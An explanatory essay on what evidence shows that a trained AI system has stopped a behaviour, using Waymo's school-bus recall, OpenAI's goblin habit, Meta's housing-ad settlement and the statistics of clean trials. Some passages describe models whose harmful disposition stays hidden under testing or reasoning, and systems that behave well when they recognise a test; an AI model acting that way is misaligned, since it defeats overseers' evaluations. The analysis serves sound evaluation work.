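# How to show that a trained AI system has stopped a behaviour

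## What "it has stopped" can mean

A trained AI system is software that gets much of its behaviour from examples and rewards instead of rules written by a programmer. Chatbots, many pricing algorithms and driverless cars work this way, at least in part. When such a system does something harmful, its maker tries to repair it, perhaps by training it further, removing bad examples from its training data, adding a filter or sending a software update. Someone else, such as a regulator, court or customer, then has to judge whether the repair worked. People mean different things by "it has stopped", and evidence that a system has stopped in one sense may not show that it has stopped in another.

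### A fix for school buses

In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached a school bus in Atlanta that was letting children off. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children and past the bus's extended stop arm.

Waymo described the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had features that kept them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses, without this problem. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and wrote a fix. After what the filing calls "successful validation", the company installed it on all 3,067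 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations after Waymo reported in a letter of 5 November that the updates were in place, though some cars may not yet have received the new software. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour trial with two cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports the district's transport director as saying that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 in total. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, also opened an inquiry. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had failed, since most of the incidents came after the date Waymo gave for completing it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles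 over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Months without a citation could mean that the behaviour has ended, that it has become rare, or that nobody has caught it.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

With ordinary software, an inspector could check that the faulty line of code had been removed. Trained systems seldom have such a line. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mainly of billions of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with the user's text to produce the next piece of text. Before training, the numbers produce nonsense. The training software compares each output with an example, or gives it a score called a reward, then adjusts the numbers slightly in a direction that would have improved the result. It repeats this a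 great many times. Nobody chooses the final values, and they can come to encode anything that happened to accompany high scores.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example of this mechanism, a habit of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors that the company's models picked up over several generations. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit came from a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to training samples without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions of goblins increased in nearly the same proportion as in samples with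 them. Some of the model's own outputs then went back into later training data.

OpenAI withdrew the personality, dropped the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the text that the model receives before it starts work in Codex, its coding tool. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the behaviour back.

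An instruction that anyone could delete kept goblins out of the model's output. It *suppressed* the behaviour, meaning that the behaviour no longer appeared in the situations that mattered but whatever produced it remained. To *remove* the behaviour, OpenAI would have had to get rid of what produced it, which lay somewhere among parameters that also do everything else the model does.

### Four claims

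Someone who announces that a behaviour has stopped may be making any of these claims, each of which generally takes more evidence than the one before:

- The test claim: the behaviour did not occur in this test.
- The rate claim: in real use, it occurs less often than some stated threshold.
- The class claim: it will not occur for any input of a stated class, for example any school bus with its stop arm out.
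- The removal claim: nothing is left in the system that could produce it.

The Waymo dispute includes all four kinds of claim. "Successful validation" is a test claim. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company also believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers in such scenarios, which is a rate claim. The Austin district wanted the cars off the road during school hours until Waymo could "guarantee" that they would comply with the law, which amounts to a class claim. The recall filing comes closest to a removal claim because it describes a change to the mechanism itself, so that the software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying put.

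Waymo and the district could both have been right, because a better record than human drivers have does not meet a demand for a guarantee. Human drivers illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, so a fleet might well do it less often per encounter and still break the law every few weeks. The raw totals cannot show whether Waymo's fleet did better, because there are far more human drivers.

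The removal claim also requires distinguishing between behaviour, disposition and capability. A *behaviour* is something the system does on a particular occasion. A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. A *capability* is something the system can do if set to the task. Benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, mostly measure capability. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that an accuracy score does not show how a model responds under uncertainty or social pressure, which depends on its dispositions.

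Most repairs should leave the capability intact. A repaired chatbot should still write about goblins when a child asks for a fairy tale, and a repaired car must still be able to drive past a school bus once the stop arm has folded back. In these cases, a removal claim means that whatever used to bring out the behaviour in the wrong circumstances (the disposition) has gone. The exceptions are cases, such as instructions for making a weapon, where the capability itself is the danger. Anyone who makes a removal claim should state whether the capability or the disposition has gone.

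### Whether anyone can prove a negative

Some negatives can be proved by checking every case, although developers under pressure sometimes reply that nobody can prove a negative. For example, anyone can prove that no prime number lies between 24 and 28 by checking 25, 26 and 27. The test claim can be proved the same way. If a test produced 500 answers, somebody can read all 500, though the proof is only as reliable as the reader.

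A claim that a system has stopped a behaviour is hard to confirm when it covers more cases than anyone can check. No finite number of correct stops can confirm that "these cars never pass a stopped school bus", though one violation would refute it. The problem is larger for language, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that finite testing can set bounds on a model's behaviour within the tested regime but does not measure its behaviour on inputs outside it.

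Class claims can sometimes be established, though. If the class is small, a tester can run every member of it. If it is large, an argument about the mechanism can sometimes establish the claim when trials cannot. For example, if a filter deletes the string "goblin" from every answer a chatbot gives, no answer will contain that string, whatever the user types. But this proof depends only on the filter's code, not on the model, so it proves very little. It doesn't support a removal claim, and the model can still write about similar creatures, such as gremlins.

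The rate claim is also a bounded negative, but a statistical one. Testing can support it to a stated level of confidence but cannot make it certain.

### When silence is evidence

Anyone who reasons that "nobody has caught it since, so it has stopped" is making an argument from ignorance, treating the lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. Textbooks list this as a fallacy, yet people rely on good versions of it every day. How good the argument is depends on how likely the search was to find the thing if it was there. Someone who opens the fridge and sees no milk can fairly conclude that there is none, but a glance through the door of a warehouse is not enough to conclude that there is no milk inside.

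Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the repair failed. Suppose that a failed repair leaves the behaviour in a share r of trials, that a successful one leaves none, and that the trials are independent. A failed repair then gets through n trials without an instance with probability (1 − r)^n, and a successful repair does so with probability 1. After n clean trials, the probability that the repair failed is

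p(1 − r)^n / [p(1 − r)^n + (1 − p)].

Start from even odds, p = 0.5, and run 100 trials, all clean:

| Rate a failed repair would show in the test | Chance that it passes all 100 trials | Probability, after the test, that the repair failed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.7% | about 2% |
| 1% | 37% | about 27% |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 48% |
| 0% (never shows under test conditions) | 100% | 50% |

The same clean result is nearly conclusive in the top row and almost uninformative in the third, and a tester seldom knows which row applies. If a failed repair is equally likely to leave a rate of 4% or 0.1%, the probability that the repair failed is still about 32% after 100 clean trials, and 98% of that probability comes from the 0.1% case. Clean trials rule out common faults first, so the remaining doubt is mostly about rare ones. Rare faults still matter when a system is used heavily. Waymo's system,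 for example, was driving about two million miles a week in 2025, according to NHTSA.

The starting odds also matter. If an earlier fix for the same fault has failed and the tester starts out 90% sure that the fault remains, 100 clean trials in the 4% case lower that probability only to about 13%. The result also depends on the grader, the person or program that decides whether an output counts as an instance. A grader that misses half of the real instances makes a 4% rate look like 2%. Starting from even odds, 100 clean trials then leave about a 12% chance that the fault remains, instead of 2%.

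Waymo's months without a citation can be assessed in the same way. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so a lack of citations there is some evidence of how the cars behave, at least on school days. In a district with no cameras, there would be few citations however the cars behaved, so a regulator could learn almost nothing from their absence.

### Dispositions that never show

The bottom row of the table describes a system that still has the disposition but does not display it when tested. No number of trials changes the probability. Philosophers have debated such cases since the 1990s, and two of their ideas are useful here.

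The debate began with a seemingly obvious definition, which David Lewis (1997) states roughly as follows in *Finkish Dispositions*: a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if exposed to the stimulus. A fragile glass, for example, is one that would break if struck. Every behavioural test relies on this idea, since the tester supplies the stimulus and watches for the response.

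C. B. Martin's counterexample is a live wire connected to a device that cuts the power the moment a conductor touches it. The wire is live, meaning disposed to pass current to whatever touches it, yet anyone who tests it by touch will find it dead. Lewis calls a disposition *finkish* if it would vanish as soon as something put it to the test. His own example is a fragile glass whose owner, a sorcerer, will cast a spell to toughen it as soon as it is struck. Until then it is exactly like every other glass from the production line, and those are fragile. Lewis therefore amended the definition so that a glass is fragile if it has some internal property, the causal basis, that would join with a blow to cause breaking if the glass kept that property for long enough.

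In other cases the causal basis remains, but something blocks its effect. A swallowed poison does not kill a person who has taken the antidote, and a glass in thick packing survives being dropped. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, calls such blockers antidotes; others call them masks. He illustrates both kinds of case with an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. If the man takes a fast-acting drug at each provocation that makes him placid, his irascibility is finkish. If he merely restrains himself, he is irascible throughout and the display is masked. He looks equally calm to an onlooker in both cases. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, applies a related distinction from Aristotle to language models. A virtuous person and a merely self-controlled one may act the same way, but only the self-controlled person acts against an inclination.

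The goblin instruction is a mask in this sense. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a less visible mask in a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. After further training on medical advice that was three-quarters subtly harmful, the model gave answers that matched those of a model trained only on correct advice. The change appeared when Kaplan switched the reasoning off. A system that recognises a test and behaves well during it could be either kind of case, depending on what the recognition does inside the system.

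Some philosophers reject this way of talking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that a glass in packing is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird object to calling something a mask when the interference is internal to the agent and more or less permanent. On that view, a repair embedded deep in a model by further training might count as a real change of disposition, even if traces of the old mechanism survived. People judging a repair don't have to settle this dispute, but they do need to know how easily the interference can be removed and who can remove it. For example, a single command removes the goblin instruction, and operators shorten or disable a model's reasoning to save money.

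Behaviour can also mislead in the opposite direction. Martin's device can work in reverse, making a dead wire live when it is touched, so that the test creates the condition it is meant to detect. Lewis describes a glass that, when struck, loses one basis for fragility and immediately gains another. It breaks, but not because of the fragility it had before. Something similar could have happened to Waymo's cars if the November update removed the fault the engineers had found and the later violations had another cause. The claim that the fault was removed would then be true, but cars would still have driven past children's school buses. NHTSA's new inquiry covers this possibility. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency wants to know whether the update worked and what caused the later incidents.

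## Stating a claim that a test can settle

Before anyone tests a repair, the people who will judge it need to specify the event that counts as the behaviour, the situations in which it might occur, the unit that counts as one trial, the rate below which the behaviour counts as stopped, the confidence level, the grader, and the exact version of the system. If they leave any of these open until the results are in, someone can choose the option that makes the repair pass.

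Parties to a lawsuit sometimes have to write such choices down. One detailed public example is the 2022 settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over who saw housing advertisements.

### The Meta settlement

The U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta in June 2022. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc.*, its complaint alleged that the algorithms choosing which users saw housing ads relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as race and sex. An advertiser can target everyone in a city and still reach mostly one group, because Meta's software predicts which users are likely to click and favours them. Earlier repairs had a poor record, and ProPublica reported that researchers kept finding the problem for years while the company pledged to fix it.

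Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). While a housing ad is running, the VRS checks who has seen it so far and raises or lowers Meta's bids for particular users, to bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one. The settlement measures the remaining gap, which it calls variance, as

V = ½ Σ |e − d|,

summed over the groups. Here d is a group's share of the ad's impressions, meaning the times the ad appeared on someone's screen. The eligible share, e, is the group's share of all the ads, from any advertiser, that people in the targeted audience saw in the previous thirty days. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50% but the ad's impressions split 40% to 60%, the variance is 10%.

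In a joint letter to the court dated 9 January 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) and Meta set targets for coverage, the share of ads that had to stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. For estimated race, 72.2% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to be within 10% by 30 April 2023, 76.1% by 31 August and 81.0% by 31 December. The letter contains 24 numerical targets, with separate figures for sex and race, for the two limits, and for ads with at least 300 impressions.

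### Seven choices

An operational definition describes an event precisely enough that two people working separately would classify the same case alike. "Fails to respect a school bus" is too loose, because a carmaker could count only police citations while a school district counts every car that moves past an extended stop arm. The settlement's definition is precise, since anyone with the data can compute a variance. But *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that it counts impressions instead of people. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, and Meta's software shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance is zero.

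The definition also permits "levelling down", which means showing the ad to fewer people in the favoured group and to no more in the other. Imana and colleagues ran identical ads with and without the VRS. In four of six pairs for a hair product, the ad reached fewer people in both groups when the VRS was on. Across all 36 pairs, the VRS reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. The variance measure covered only sex and estimated race, although the complaint had also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin.

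Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should have to publish the assumptions behind an evaluation and defend them to outside experts. Tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, rest on the assumption that a system that fails the test task could not do the dangerous task either. The matching assumption for a repair is that the measure could not look good while the harm continued, and the example of the woman who sees the same ad 100 times shows that this can be false.

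The population is the set of situations from which the tester draws cases. A developer can pass the test by filling the population with easy situations, such as school buses parked in an empty lot in good light. Readers can also wrongly apply a sound result to a population that nobody tested. Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement's targets did not cover. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, about 43–44% of its audience was Black. Under the job and credit labels the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without the VRS. They tested only one ad on three audiences, but the result gives reason not to treat the housing figures as evidence about job ads.

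The same behaviour can have very different rates depending on what counts as one trial. If a chatbot misbehaves in 1% of its replies, independently each time, then about 18% of twenty-reply conversations contain an instance. A car that passes one in every hundred stopped school buses has a tiny rate per mile, because it meets few buses. The developer will usually prefer to count by reply or by mile, because those units give lower rates.

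Meta's compliance was measured per ad, so an ad with 1,000 impressions counted as much as one with a million. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues used 32,867 political ads from 2024 as a stand-in for housing ads. The final target for race let 19% of larger ads exceed the 10% limit, and the largest 19% of ads in the sample accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. Meta could therefore have exempted its largest advertisers and still complied, though nobody has shown that it did.

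The threshold has to be set before the results are known, since anyone who has seen the results can choose one that the system meets. Meta and the department did this by filing their targets the day before the first reporting period began. However, their letter does not explain why 81% of ads was enough, rather than 70% or 95%.

Testers can also change the verdict by choosing a different confidence level. After 100 clean trials, the upper bound (the highest rate still compatible with the result) is about 3% at 95% confidence but only 0.7% at 50% confidence. If the threshold is 1%, the system fails at 95% confidence but passes at 50%.

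Confidence matters even when the parties count every ad, as they did with Meta, because Meta estimated the eligible shares for each ad from a sample of users. Its reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, examined the effect of samples of 385 users or fewer because a sample of 385 has a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, as wide as the stricter of the two variance limits. Most samples were much larger. Meta aimed for 6,000 users, which gives a margin of about 1.3 points.

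A system can pass a test because a loose grader misses instances of the behaviour, as a search for the word "goblin" misses gremlins. The developer may also narrow the grader's criteria after the test until they exclude the cases that would fail the system.

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. For a chatbot, the version includes the parameters, the standing instructions, any filters, and settings such as whether the model reasons before answering. Meta's reports covered successive four-month periods, which is sensible for a system whose code and data keep changing.

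### The rate before the repair

A clean result is stronger evidence for a repair if the unrepaired system would have failed the same test. If the old version also produces no instances of the behaviour in 500 trials, the result is almost no evidence that the repair worked. In the experiments by Imana and colleagues, the variance for sex was below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs even with the VRS off, so low variance with it on is weak evidence that the VRS did anything. The evidence is stronger for race, where all 18 ads were above 10% with the VRS off and below 10% with it on.

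Even that contrast needs some caution, because Imana and colleagues had no access to the true eligible shares. They estimated them from the average audience of the VRS ads, assuming the system worked as intended, which tends to make the VRS ads look close to the target. The experiment shows more directly that different ads reached a similar racial mix once the VRS was on.

The joint letter gives no coverage figures from before the VRS, so its targets alone cannot show how much Meta had to improve.

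The tester also has to use the same instrument before and after. If a school district installs cameras on its buses after a software update, it may record more violations even though the cars are committing fewer. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) measures how much a result can change when Meta adds random noise to its race data to protect users' privacy. Guidehouse created artificial ads and calculated that their coverage at the 5% limit was 54.2% without the noise and averaged 32.9% with it. Someone who measured with noise before a repair and without it afterwards would have reported a gain of 21 percentage points even though no ad had changed. The effect was unusually large because many of the artificial ads were close to the limit.

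The simplest safeguard is to keep the unrepaired version, run both versions on the same cases, and shuffle the outputs so that the grader cannot tell which version produced each output.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case for publishing results from both before and after mitigation. It mainly concerns dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge of chemical weapons. A model that gives no help with a weapon may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and refuse to share it. The result after mitigation is the same in both cases, but a model that has the knowledge becomes dangerous if someone gets around its safeguards. The result before mitigation shows what the model could do, but not whether the safeguards work.

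*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compares two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests. The researchers could not obtain either model without its safeguards, so they tested related knowledge with harmless-looking questions instead. On these, o1 scored 70–75% and Gemini 45%. If the safeguards failed, o1 would probably be more useful to an attacker.

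When Bowen and colleagues surveyed companies in early 2025, few published results for a model both with and without its safeguards, although OpenAI had done so for o1. One objection to publishing both is that detailed results from an unprotected model could help attackers. Bowen and colleagues reply that a company can publish whether the model crossed a stated threshold and give the details to government. There may also be no earlier version without safeguards to test, because developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. They then have to build an unrestricted version, which may not be fully unrestricted. Meta described some of its tests as "without guardrails", yet the models in them still refused requests.

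### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose a test supports an upper bound of 0.6% on the share of replies that the grader flags. If the grader catches only 70% of real instances and never flags a harmless reply, the upper bound on the share of real instances is 0.6% / 0.7, or about 0.86%. With a threshold of 0.75%, the system would pass without this correction but fail with it.

False alarms push the count the other way. Let s be the grader's sensitivity, f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, and r the true rate. The flagged rate q is then

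q = sr + f(1 − r), so r = (q − f) / (s − f).

If 20 of 10,000 replies are real instances of the behaviour, the true rate is 0.2%. A grader with s = 70% and f = 0.5% catches 14 of them and wrongly flags about 50 harmless replies, which gives a measured rate of 0.64%, more than three times the true rate. The formula recovers the 0.2% only if f is accurate, and when the behaviour is rare, a small error in f causes a large error in the estimate. A tester who believed f was 0.6% would get about 0.06%, and one who believed it was 0.4% would get about 0.34%.

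It is usually better for people to read every flagged reply. Here they would read 64, keep 14 and discard the rest, so they would only have to estimate the misses. Reading the flagged replies also removes the temptation to eliminate false alarms by making the grader less sensitive, which would cause it to miss more real instances.

A hand-labelled sample can be used to estimate both error rates, but random sampling works well only for false alarms. This grader would wrongly flag about five of 1,000 harmless replies, which is enough for a rough estimate. Misses are much harder to find because only six real instances remain among the 9,936 unflagged replies, and a random 1,000 of those replies will more often than not contain none.

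The tester can estimate the grader's sensitivity using real instances from the unrepaired system. Suppose that people label that system's outputs by hand, without seeing the grader's verdicts, until they have 200 real instances, and that the grader catches 140 of them. That gives a sensitivity of 70%, with a 95% confidence range of about 63% to 76%. A cautious tester would use the low end, which raises the upper bound from 0.86% to about 0.95%. Two people should label each case independently, because people make mistakes too. The estimate may still be too high for the repaired system, because the repair may have removed the obvious instances and left subtle ones, which the grader would miss more often.

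Meta's grader has a similar problem. Meta does not ask users their race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes. Suppose there are two groups and the method puts 20% of each into the other. If it makes these errors equally often in the eligible and actual audiences, a true variance of 15% will be measured as 9% and pass the 10% limit. The real error rate is not public, so nobody outside Meta can correct for it. The privacy noise mostly raised the measured variance, which made the limit harder for Meta to meet.

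A later settlement, reached by Meta and US states in 2026 and subject to a judge's approval, limits the error rates of the detectors, which are age checks for young users. Biometric Update's *Meta agrees to enhanced age assurance in $18B settlement* reports that commercial checks may have a false positive rate (presumably, minors passed as adults) of at most 3% for users aged 13 to 15 and 10% for those aged 16 and 17. An independent tester must certify the rates.

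### What the reviewer verified

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid for its work, and the Justice Department consented. Guidehouse found Meta in compliance in its first report, and again in its fifth, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Variance within | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
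|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, sex | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5%, sex | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10%, estimated race | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5%, estimated race | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The margins were sometimes small. In what appears to be the report for the last four months of 2023, Guidehouse gives coverage for race, among ads with at least 300 impressions, of 81.3% against a target of 80.1%.

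Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly on every measure, but they used totals that Meta supplied, so the match confirms only the arithmetic. Guidehouse had no records of individual users and, as Imana and colleagues note, ran no test ads. It examined the method with artificial data and found that coverage was sensitive to the cut-off for assigning someone to a racial group, though it accepted Meta's 50% cut-off because that was standard practice. The calculations also left out some real impressions, such as those where Meta did not know the user's sex, but Guidehouse found these gaps too small to change the verdict.

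*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) argues that Meta should release enough data for a fully independent audit. It also argues that the goal should not depend on past ad delivery the way the eligible shares do.

The joint letter set the agreement to end on 27 June 2026, regardless of any test result. The Justice Department last updated its public pages on the case in January 2025, so they do not show whether the agreement ended on schedule. The latest report listed there covers the period to August 2024, so the pages contain no assessment of the last 22 months of the term.

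## How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a tester runs 500 new cases through a repaired chatbot and a reliable grader finds no instance of the target behaviour. A chatbot that misbehaved once in every thousand replies would still pass this test about 61% of the time, so anyone relying on the result needs to know the highest rate of misbehaviour that remains plausible.

### The zero-failure bound

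If the behaviour occurs with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. For an upper bound at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Statisticians call it the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero, as Colombi, Beraha and colleagues recount in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). Medical researchers have since recommended reporting an upper bound for complications that have not yet occurred.

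| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate (95%) | Expected incidents per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 |

The 95% means that a system whose true rate is above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of completing every trial without showing the behaviour. The probability that the rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on the starting odds, as in the Bayesian calculation for the school-bus repair.

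The last column matters most to the people exposed to the system. If a fleet of driverless cars meets 1,000 stopped school buses a week, 500 clean encounters are compatible with six violations a week. If a chatbot gives a billion replies a day, 300,000 clean trials are compatible with 10,000 incidents a day.

By the same arithmetic, a tester needs about 3N clean trials to support the claim that a system will average less than one incident in N uses. Reliability engineers faced this problem long before language models. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, cite Littlewood and Strigini (1993) for the point that showing a very small failure probability by testing takes a very large number of trials. If a flight-control program may fail at most once in a billion hours, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000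 years for one copy of the program or 340 years for a thousand copies. Any repair restarts the count, because the earlier hours came from a different program.

A program could be that reliable even if no one could show it by testing alone. Some of the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as an argument about how the program works.

### Allowing for a few failures

A test that permits no failures will often reject a good repair. Suppose that the threshold rate is 0.6% and the repair has cut the true rate to 0.1%. The system is well below the threshold, but it still has a 39% chance of at least one failure in 500 trials. The test's statistical *power*, here meaning its chance of passing a system that meets the threshold, is therefore only 61%.

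A tester can increase the test's power by running more trials and allowing a few failures. The binomial formula then gives the exact probability of seeing k or fewer failures at each possible rate. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is roughly 4.7/n after one failure in n trials and 6.3/n after two. A test of 1,050 trials that allows up to two failures therefore protects against a 0.6% rate as well as 500 clean trials do, and the system with the 0.1% rate passes it about 91% of the time.

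The tester has to choose between these designs in advance. Someone who plans 500 trials, extends the test to about 790 after one failure, and extends it again to 1,050 after a second is running three tests and accepting whichever one passes. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 0.6% would then pass about 9% of the time, instead of 5%.

Sequential tests let the tester look at the results after every trial without this penalty. The tester chooses an unacceptable failure rate, here 0.6%, and an acceptable one, here 0.1%. After each trial, the tester divides the probability of the results so far at the acceptable rate by their probability at the unacceptable rate. Each clean trial raises this ratio by about 0.5%, and each failure divides it by six. If the tester passes the system only when the ratio reaches 20, a system with the unacceptable rate has at most a 5% chance of passing, however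 long the test runs. A system with no failures passes after about 600 trials, and each failure adds about 360 more.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi develop exact and sequential tests for claims that a model cannot do something at a rate that matters for policy. Their sequential procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. When they applied the tests to published evaluations, they found that several well-known negative results had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. The tests assume that trials are independent.

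Checking many behaviours at once also takes more trials. If a tester checks 20 behaviours in the same 500 trials and wants to be 95% confident about all of them together, the upper bound on the rate of each behaviour that never appears is ln(20/0.05)/500, or 1.2%, twice the bound for a single behaviour. Colombi and colleagues show that correcting only for the behaviours that did not appear makes the bound too low, because the tester has used the data to choose which claims to make. They derive a more careful bound that does use the pattern of results. They also prove that when the list of possible categories is unlimited, no useful bound can follow from the number of trials alone. A developer who claims that a repair introduced no new bad behaviour of any kind faces a similar problem, unless someone first lists the behaviours to look for.

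### Repeating the same cases

All these calculations treat the trials as independent, but testers often run the same case many times. Suppose the 500 trials are 25 scenarios repeated 20 times each. If a repaired car handles one scenario correctly, it will probably do so again, and repeating that scenario adds little information about the others.

The standard correction is to divide the number of trials by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. ρ is 0 if repeated runs are as independent as runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 500 trials provide about as much information as 48 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 6%.

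Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this substitution a rough approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each scenario have its own failure rate. For this example, that model gives a bound of about 3.3%. If every scenario either always fails or never fails, the test amounts to only 25 trials and the bound is about 11%. The clean runs cannot show which figure is right, because the correlation between runs of the same scenario can only be estimated when outcomes differ. The tester could estimate it from the unrepaired system, which fails in some runs, or count each scenario once and accept the bound of 11%. Running 500 different scenarios would be better still.

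Repeated runs are useful for finding rare failures on a particular input. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most probable answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

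Some of the increase may come from the grading software. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never misbehaved. But the experiment still shows that a single clean answer to each request is weak evidence of what thousands of people will receive when they make the same request.

### What a clean benchmark can distinguish

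An upper bound shows which rates a clean result does not rule out. Kaur instead uses the likelihood ratio to calculate how far the result should shift someone's belief between two particular rates. This ratio is the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one. A ratio near 1 means the result is almost no evidence for either rate over the other.

Kaur considers AdvBench, a widely used benchmark with 520 harmful prompts. A model that misbehaves on 0.1% of such prompts has a 59% chance of answering all 520 cleanly. If a repair halves the rate to 0.05%, the chance rises to 77%. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77, so someone who started with even odds would still give a 44% probability to the higher rate after seeing 520 clean answers. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, so a clean result would be strong evidence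 for the lower rate.

Shifting the odds by a factor of ten takes 458 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1%, and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. Kaur assumes nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts. Under that limit, a clean benchmark cannot shift the odds by a factor of two for behaviours rarer than about 1 in 70,000. Kaur concludes that, for behaviours this rare, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

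These figures depend on comparing a rate with half of itself. A developer who says that a behaviour has stopped usually means something stronger. Comparing a rate of 0.1% with no misbehaviour at all gives a likelihood ratio of 0.59 for 520 clean prompts, which is stronger evidence than a ratio of 0.77 would be, but still weak. Kaur also assumes the harm rates instead of measuring them, and acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is elementary and dates from 1983.

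A single failure can also be weak evidence about a failure rate. One failure in 520 prompts favours a rate of 0.1% over 0.05% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.54. It favours 0.25% over 0.5%, because at 0.5% the tester would expect two or three failures. One failure is still enough to refute a class claim.

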